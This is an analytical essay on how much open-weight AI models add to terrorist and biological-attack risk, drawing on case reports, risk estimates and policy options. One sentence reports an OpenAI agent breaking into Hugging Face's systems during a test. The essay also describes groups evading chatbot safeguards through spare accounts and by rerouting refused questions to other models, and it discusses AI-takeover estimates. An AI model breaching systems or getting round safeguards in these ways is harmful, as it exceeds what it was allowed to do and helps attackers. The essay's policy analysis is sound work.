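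But the explosion in Delhi came from a car. The suspect may well have learned something about rockets from ChatGPT, but that wouldn't show that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The suspect also used YouTube, which suggests that at least some of the same help was available without AI.

The British Columbia shooting reveals more about what a closed service can notice. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police about the shooter, but the company did not. The province has since announced that it will sue. Even if ChatGPT did not make the attacker more capable, OpenAI had a chance to intervene because it could see the conversations. No one would have had that chance if the attacker had used a model on their own computer.

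Often the public can't learn even this much, because security agencies don't release the details. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, opens with the case of the Montreal teenager. Police alleged that AI played a part in the possible planning, but the details are still secret.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) documented a marked rise in cases like these that year. We should expect some rise even if AI doesn't help attackers, because as more people use AI, more attackers will too. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but he doesn't think AI will necessarily make attacks more frequent or more successful.

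### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who studied the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They told her that both main factions had set up AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to commanders or the unit and received answers back.

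ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* estimates that these units have five to 20 people. From about 2023, Islamic State operatives trained members of their allied faction and supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters reportedly attended one session.

The units asked AI for help identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons, improving bombs, planning attacks and reviewing what had gone wrong. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better tactics. One recalled that the group sent 200 fighters on one attack and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense.

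The advice didn't always work. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a faction that used AI to help its fighters copy a motorcycle jump from a film, so they could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. The jump required tacit knowledge, which most of the fighters couldn't get from an explanation. But a group willing to lose 18 people in practice can acquire skills that a more cautious group can't.

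Former members of two rival Boko Haram factions described similar arrangements for using AI, so the group probably did adopt it in an organised way. How much it helped is much less certain. The evidence comes from former members' memories of what worked, and the men who brought AI training came through the same networks that had long carried bomb-making and drone skills. If bombs became more powerful after a visit from Islamic State, the visitors' own expertise may have contributed more than the chatbot. Boko Haram was also extremely dangerous already. ASIS International puts the conflict's death toll at about 43,000.

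Juelich's study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. It says that several improvements together made complex operations possible, such as drone attacks on several sites at once, which "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone", but this compares several improvements with one rather than the group with and without AI. AI presumably helped with some of the group's attacks that killed people, but nobody has estimated how many of those people would otherwise have lived.

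The group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and Meta did so at the time, but the group appears to have used all six as online services. Former members talked about subscriptions and blocked accounts, which people don't have when they run a model on their own computers. So the case is mainly evidence about services whose providers could have stopped the misuse, and it shows that a trained group got around their safeguards.

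Boko Haram got help from closed services, but it needed trained users, outside coaching and spare accounts to do so. An altered open-weight model would make all three unnecessary, which weakens the defence of open release that closed services helped the terrorists anyway.

The evidence is also getting old. ASIS International dates the AI use mainly to 2024. Accounts of the study disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 to 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. AI companies say their safeguards have improved greatly since 2024. If closed services have become harder to misuse, a similar group would now have more reason to try an open model, and it could download one much better than anything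 it was paying for in 2024. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one provider don't make society safer while other providers don't care.

Some former Boko Haram members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. But Juelich describes the group's use of AI as still conventional, and nothing in the public accounts suggests it asked AI for help with a biological weapon.

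### Missile builders and biologists

A company that runs a closed model can look at what users typed, while interviews rely on what people remember and choose to disclose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

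In one case, a cell in northern Yemen, which the Houthi movement largely controls, was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once with different jobs. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The cell fired a guided rocket in a field test that apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

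This is probably the best public example of AI giving a weapons group something it would otherwise have had to find elsewhere. The cell already had the hardware and considerable expertise, so Claude mostly provided skilled labour. Such help would have made it easier for Aum Shinrikyo to get expertise without giving up secrecy. But Claude is a closed model, and this group was exposed because it used one. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to its partners, but by then the cell had built simulation software that worked offline and could still be used after the ban.

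Anthropic also describes a small team in Russia that used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Each drone was designed to carry a small language model to help decide whether to attack, observe or return. A model on a drone has to work without its developer's service, so it was very likely an open-weight model unless the team had trained its own. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but no casualties are known. If this counts as a case involving an open model, the model was meant to be part of the weapon rather than to advise anyone on how to build it.

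The report's five biology cases are harder to classify. All the users were working scientists, several doing state-supported research, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Some of the work could have made viruses more dangerous, but it could also have helped with vaccines or early warning. No one is known to have been hurt. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

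Two cases involving Claude show how people respond when a closed model refuses. One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers sent questions to a more permissive competitor when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In the other case, the safeguards worked better and confined a researcher to older, weaker versions of Claude. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help from them.

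Anthropic does not say whether the competitor's model was open. But if people already take their refused questions elsewhere, an open-weight model that doesn't refuse is an obvious choice. In that case, how much a closed service's safeguards help depends partly on how capable that open model is.

### Does making terrorists more efficient matter?

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They point out that terrorists prefer weapons they know, and that attacks often fail because people panic, make mistakes or can't organise themselves, problems that a chatbot doesn't solve. They expect less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent, with few additional sophisticated attacks.

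In a September 2025 review of individual cases for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), David Wells found no public case in which AI appeared to provide a capability that would have been hard to get another way.

Sceptics can also point to earlier alarms, such as President Obama's 2009 warning that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". By the spring of 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Money and attention spent on an imagined threat can't go towards preventing attacks with guns and vehicles, which terrorists actually use.

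Others think the sceptics have not kept up with the evidence. For several years, the main known use of AI by groups such as Islamic State was propaganda, and many people expected that to continue. Juelich found that adoption was much faster and more systematic than she had expected. Broekaert and Webber found that attackers had used chatbots for research and step-by-step guidance. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information without AI. He worries more that a chatbot can hold a conversation, which makes it more like "a bomb-making coach" than a bomb-making manual.

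The two sides agree more than they seem to about how terrorists use AI. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who has studied the same question, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists mainly use it for "operational assistance", such as choosing targets and getting basic bomb-making guidance. This is more than propaganda, but it is also what the sceptics mean when they say AI makes existing activities more efficient. The two sides mostly disagree about whether that efficiency should worry us.

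Even small improvements from AI should matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, as Byman and Subrahmanian acknowledge. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a year and kills ten people in each. If AI makes those attacks 10% deadlier, the group kills another 100 people a year without doing anything new.

The same 10% adds almost nothing for a group whose chance of causing an epidemic was one in a million. None of the cases described here shows AI removing an obstacle to such an attack. Boko Haram's experience is good evidence that terrorists will seek AI's help with weapons they already use, but we can infer little from it about how much AI would help them in a laboratory.

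### What stays hidden

No CBRN plot involving an open-weight model appears to have become public. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a future event. Few attackers of any kind are known to have gotten advice from a downloaded model.

This is partly because no company can review what people ask a downloaded model, the way Anthropic reviewed the Yemeni cell's requests. Outsiders usually learn about such conversations only if the user talks, or if police seize the user's computer after an arrest or attack and publish what they find. Hersman adds that the existing evidence is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers, with no safe way to combine it.

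A case from Mali shows how indirectly the use of open models can be discovered. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, and the finished platform ran on a language model on the service's premises. Anthropic knew about the local model only because the consultant had used Claude. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept working.

How much can we infer from a lack of known cases? Suppose 50 people have used a downloaded model to help plan violence, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming publicly known. The chance that we know of none of them is

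0.99^50 ≈ 61%

so a blank record would be unsurprising. If each had a 1 in 5 chance of becoming known, the chance of a blank record would be only about 1 in 70,000. The true detection rate is unknown, and it is probably much lower for people who only asked questions than for people who went on to attack somebody.

The bias therefore makes us far more likely to miss preparations than deaths. A chemical attack that killed a hundred people would be hard to miss, and investigators would search the attackers' computers, so we can be fairly confident that open-weight models haven't yet contributed to many such attacks. We can be less confident about biological attacks, because a deliberate outbreak of a disease that already circulates could look natural.

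There is also some evidence that cases involving downloaded models really are scarce. ChatGPT also dominates the cases that begin with an arrest or an attack, which should be less biased than those a company detects because police can find a downloaded model on a seized computer. Researchers at Moonshot, an American organisation that works against online extremism and is unrelated to Moonshot AI, found extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to DW. They would have less reason to do that if they had a good downloaded model.

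But most people use ChatGPT, so its prominence doesn't show that attackers avoid open models. A company may still hold conversations that an attacker has deleted, whereas deleted conversations with a model run on the attacker's own computer may be impossible to recover. Most of the detailed evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, when open models were much weaker than they are now.

The record could also become less informative over time. If closed services get better at catching attackers, careful attackers will have more reason to switch to downloaded models, and the number of known cases could fall even as misuse increases.

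## How large is the added risk, and what does openness give in return?

Attackers leave few traces when they use a downloaded model, so researchers can only estimate the added risk. Most estimates concern epidemics, which would account for nearly all the expected deaths.

### From a small probability to a large number

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who worried about copycat attacks, considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt thought that releasing such models would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year, and put Covid's death toll at around 30 million. Taking exactly 0.1%,

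0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

The result moves in step with the probability, which is the part nobody knows.

| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Average wait for one | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 30,000 |
| 1% | 100 years | 300,000 |

At a 0.1% chance per year, centuries will probably pass without an attack. But CBRN terrorism killed about 32 people a year between 1990 and 2020, according to the Maryland database, so even the figure in the top row is almost a hundred times the historical average. A very unlikely event can therefore deserve more attention than a common one.

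Greenblatt's own total is higher still, at perhaps 100,000 deaths a year, "with a lot of uncertainty". At 30 million deaths per pandemic, that would require an added chance of about 0.33% a year, compared with Greenblatt's 0.1%. Some of the difference may come from pandemics worse than Covid, since a few extremely deadly ones would raise the average death toll. Greenblatt didn't derive the 0.1% step by step, and one reader thought it was too low.

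The estimate compares a world where such models are open with one where only closed models have the ability and their safeguards work well. ChatGPT's answers about poisons suggest that real safeguards are weaker than this, so openness probably adds less risk than estimated. The estimate also applies only to models that significantly help amateurs, and the 2025 laboratory trial didn't establish that the models of the time did.

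### Estimates for AI in general

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

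Most of the experts didn't expect AI to pass the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. This doesn't necessarily mean that the experts' estimate is now 1.5%, because they may have been treating early success on the test as a sign of fast progress in general. Parry and colleagues put a similar question to a similar group after the 2025 laboratory trial, months after o3's result. The median was 0.2%, so those respondents evidently didn't think that passing a written test had made an epidemic five times as likely.

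Righetti's report for GovAI covers a narrower danger, a virus engineered by one person or a very small group. It estimates a 0.15% chance each year that such a virus causes an epidemic. That chance would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. Expected deaths would then rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, or to 50,000 if AI also helped people discover new viruses. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report's risk model and gave somewhat lower estimates. They put the rise in the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1% to 0.6%, and the rise in expected annual deaths at 2,000 to 8,000.

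Mid-2025 models probably hadn't passed the first threshold. Even at the top of the laboratory trial's confidence interval, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 17.3%, just over the ten-percentage-point increase the threshold requires, and the trial's tasks were easier than the complete job.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without the AI ability | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
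| Greenblatt | Pandemic like Covid-19 | No figure | Somewhat more than 0.1 points higher |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |

Only Greenblatt's estimate is about open release. The other two are about AI in general, and open release is responsible for only the part of the harm that closed services would have prevented. For example, if closed services would stop half of the attackers who need AI's help, 6,000 of Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths would be due to openness. If they would stop only one in ten, the figure would be 1,200. Both figures assume that no earlier open model would have helped the attackers just as much, and the open models already available keep improving.

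The three estimates support each other less than they appear to, because they aren't independent. Righetti worked on both the survey and the GovAI report, the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the GovAI review, and Greenblatt believed the 100,000 figure was similar to what experts in the field thought.

### Why critics distrust these numbers

Righetti's model multiplies six uncertain quantities, including how many people are able to attack, how many of them would try, and how many would die. If each of six independent guesses could be three times too high or too low, their product could easily be about 15 times too high or too low (3 to the power √6). Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths once AI passes both thresholds is similarly wide, from 1,200 to 305,000.

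With a range that wide, the choice of average matters. The 14,000 is a median, so half of the simulated results are above it and half are below. A mean gives more weight to the worst cases, and it would be nearer 60,000 if the distribution is lognormal, the usual shape for a product of many factors.

Experience won't correct the estimates quickly either. The chance of ten years without an attack is 99% if the true risk is 0.1% a year, and still 90% if it is 1%. A decade without an attack would therefore do little to settle a tenfold disagreement between forecasters.

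Earlier attempts to estimate such risks are not encouraging. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. In a 2005 survey, experts gave even odds of a CBRN attack within five years. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch soon began its chlorine bombings, so the forecast held up in a literal sense. But the experts presumably feared something deadlier than an attack in which the chlorine itself killed nobody.

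*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that judging the added risk requires both a sound account of how AI could increase the danger and a reliable way to test that account. It found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited. Some of the researchers worked for Mistral and Cohere, which build language models, but the description was fair in 2024. The 2025 trial has since improved the evidence on laboratory skills, but not on how many people would attack. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center objects that people often base the threats they anticipate on speculative worst cases rather than on what terrorists have demonstrably done.

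A risk model can also leave out dangers nobody has imagined. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this the central limitation of current risk analysis, since analysts can't give a probability to an event they haven't thought of. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose generating catastrophic scenarios systematically and refining them before anyone tries to quantify them. This might catch some omissions, but it would also produce more of the hypothetical threats the sceptics complain about.

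The estimates show which guesses matter most, and one of the most important is the number of willing attackers. People who reject every estimate still have to decide whether to allow a release. If they allow it because nobody has proved the danger, they are in effect guessing that the risk is low.

### The benefits, and how to count them

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping the most capable models closed but lists many benefits of open weights. People can run a model privately and adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised job. Scientists can repeat each other's experiments on a model that doesn't change, and auditors can examine it without the company's permission. New businesses can enter the market, and fewer customers depend on a handful of providers.

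Dependence on a provider became a practical problem on 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 the next day and, according to Lawfare, advertised access without borders. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, which makes it attractive to a hospital or a foreign government but also dangerous in the wrong hands.

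The benefits of openness are hard to value in money. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models' economic effects, so they relied on studies from related fields. One projected that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, and another attributed €65–95 billion a year in the European Union to open science.

Greenblatt valued the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and calculated that open release would have to increase world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% to make up for them. Open models would do so if they were worth as much as open-source software. But Greenblatt was comparing open release with offering the same model as a closed service, which would provide much of the same economic benefit, and doubted that openness alone was worth so much.

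Defenders of open release usually ask critics to count only the marginal risk, and they should likewise count only the marginal benefit. If people can already download a model almost as good, a new release adds little danger but also little benefit for a scientist or a small business. A model far ahead of other open models adds more danger and more benefit.

### Paying with lives for safety research

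Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that the benefits of releasing these models probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights could reduce the larger danger of AI systems taking control from humans. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings and retrain it for experiments, and open release also makes the public more aware of what AI can do. Both might make a takeover less likely.

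This argument depends mostly on the size of the larger danger. Greenblatt expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people, through takeover and other causes. To offset 100,000 deaths a year, each year of open release would need to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000. The estimates of pandemic risk have the same weakness, because a tiny guessed effect can outweigh almost anything when it is multiplied by an enormous harm. Anyone who rejects that reasoning as a case against open models should reject it here too.

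Safety researchers may also make little use of the largest open models. One reader looked for studies that used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and found little. Researchers seemed to prefer much smaller models, which are easier to run. If so, developers could keep publishing small models and hold back the largest, and research would lose little until the small ones became dangerous too. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some fairly large models and that better tools would let them use larger ones, but he accepted a substantial chance that further open models would basically not matter.

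Greenblatt would not campaign for releasing such models, given the "large tax in blood", but also thought people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing them. This conclusion depends on conditions that could change. Open weights would add much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Greenblatt also expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and operate without human help.

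### Can defenders keep up?

One reader of Jeff Kaufman's essay on future attackers said it made the common mistake of imagining a terrorist with a powerful open model while everyone else was stuck with the technology of 2023. The reader argued that the police and the companies that make DNA to order would have the same model and could use it to recognise suspicious orders. They might even need a version without refusals, since a model that won't discuss weapons can't easily be used to detect them.

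In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

Kaufman answered that biology currently favours attackers much more than defenders. In 2023, when they had this exchange, screening of DNA orders was far from universal, and no law required it.

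Attackers need to succeed only once, so defenders are less likely to prevent every attack as the number of attempts grows. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, they have about a 90% chance of stopping ten in a row, but only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred. If AI leads ten times as many people to try, defenders must cut the share of attempts that succeed to about a tenth of what it was to keep the overall risk the same, and giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee that.

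But the saying leaves out how many things an attacker has to get right. If a plot must pass five independent checks and each catches 30% of plots, 17% get through. If each check catches 50%, only 3% do. Small improvements at several stages compound for the defenders, much as small improvements in an attacker's skills would compound for the attacker. Equal access to AI doesn't determine whether the advantage attackers get from their numbers is larger than the advantage defenders get from the number of steps in a plot.

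Timing probably matters more. Kaufman's reader thought that making both sides equally smarter would help defenders in the long run, but in the short run people could invent attacks faster than others could prepare. The reader suggested giving defenders a new model first. Kaufman agreed in principle, but thought the repairs would take much longer than the 90 days software companies often get to fix a flaw. The repairs would include checking the customers of biology companies and restricting some specialised biological models.

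Developers can give defenders early access without publishing the weights, since a closed service can loosen its restrictions for a DNA company or a police force. Open weights still help defenders who can't send confidential data to a foreign company, can't afford the service or might lose access on a government's orders. This benefit is smaller than supporters suggest when they compare an open model with no model.

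### What can still work after other countries publish?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), independent measures placed the model within one generation of the best American ones. An American company now protects hardly anyone by withholding a model comparable to Kimi K3, but withholding a much stronger one still prevents people from downloading that level of ability until open models catch up.

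Developers can use that delay more deliberately by releasing a model in stages. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can reduce its risks. Tse and colleagues describe intermediate steps, such as access for approved researchers, which let developers and defenders see how people use a model before access widens. A developer can stop at any step until it publishes the weights. Staging doesn't prevent a rival from skipping these steps, and it is most useful for a model that has no open equivalent yet.

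Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data. Greenblatt considered this the least a company should do before publishing a model that might substantially help amateurs. It should make small models only slightly less useful, because people who need help with virology mostly choose larger ones. But filtering protects only the filtered model and its descendants, so it loses much of its value once an equally good unfiltered model is available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that AI systems may help people restore abilities that developers filtered out of specialised biological tools.

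Screening orders for synthetic DNA remains useful after a foreign release, because it works whatever model a customer used. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if governments required DNA companies to screen customers and orders, and AI companies also protected their models against tricks that get round refusals.

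However, this package also included a requirement that frontier models have closed weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline finding omits this condition, which appears only later in the summary. The 0.4% forecast therefore doesn't apply to a world with DNA screening and strong open models. Such a world has only part of the package, so its risk presumably lies between 0.4% and 1.25%.

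Even part of the reduction could be worth paying for. The full package lowers the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Each epidemic in this survey kills more than 100,000 people, so the package would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. Based on Righetti's figures, a life is worth about $8 million, so preventing those deaths would be worth about $7 billion a year. Screening would not stop a chemical attack, but it would still be useful if every estimate of AI's contribution were too high, because people could also misuse synthetic DNA without AI.

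Tse and colleagues think that once weights are public, the main remaining places to control access are distribution platforms and the companies that run models for others, for example by checking who their customers are. Researchers have also proposed a searchable map of open models to help identify altered versions. These controls might stop a casual user who expects to find a model that won't refuse requests in a few minutes, but they wouldn't affect a copy on a private disk or a website in a country that doesn't cooperate. Similarly, ChinaTechNews notes that an American ban on Chinese models would leave the rest of the world free to use them.

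Just Security argues that export controls on model weights would be porous and might reduce American influence, and that governments should instead match how each model is released to its risk. The Biden administration's planned controls on weights covered only closed models.

Controls on chips act earlier, when a model is trained, because training a strong model takes far more computing than running one. They could slow the next open model but can't undo the release of existing ones. Their record is mixed. According to another article in Just Security, Chinese companies have kept releasing more capable models despite the American restrictions. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips and on the answers of American models, but that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Either the controls failed to keep banned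 chips from Moonshot, or a company can build such a model without violating them. Kyle Chan suggested that the shortage of chips may even encourage open release.

### Predictions that could prove somebody wrong

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich (who interviewed the former Boko Haram members) and others tried to make the debate easier to settle by publishing nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. The predictions are at the end of their paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

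In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the paper. The paper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the danger to come mainly from biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and he expects the AI involved to be either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

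That last prediction could not easily turn out wrong, but it would if the attackers used a well-protected closed model or an older closed one that was no longer at the frontier. Which of Casper's two possibilities comes true matters more for the dispute about open release. If attackers relied on a badly protected closed service, banning open models wouldn't have stopped them. But if they used an open model after closed services had refused to help, people worried about open release would have the kind of case they currently lack.

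Investigators would still have to show that the model gave the attackers something they lacked. The threshold also includes cyberattacks that cost $1 billion and hurt nobody, which would be little evidence of whether AI helps people build biological weapons.

The predictions are about how a major attack would happen, so they can't be tested until there is one. Sceptics could say what evidence short of an attack would change their minds, such as a laboratory trial in which an altered open model makes novices several times as likely to succeed. Those who are worried could say how many trials in which newer models gave novices little help would persuade them to lower their estimates.
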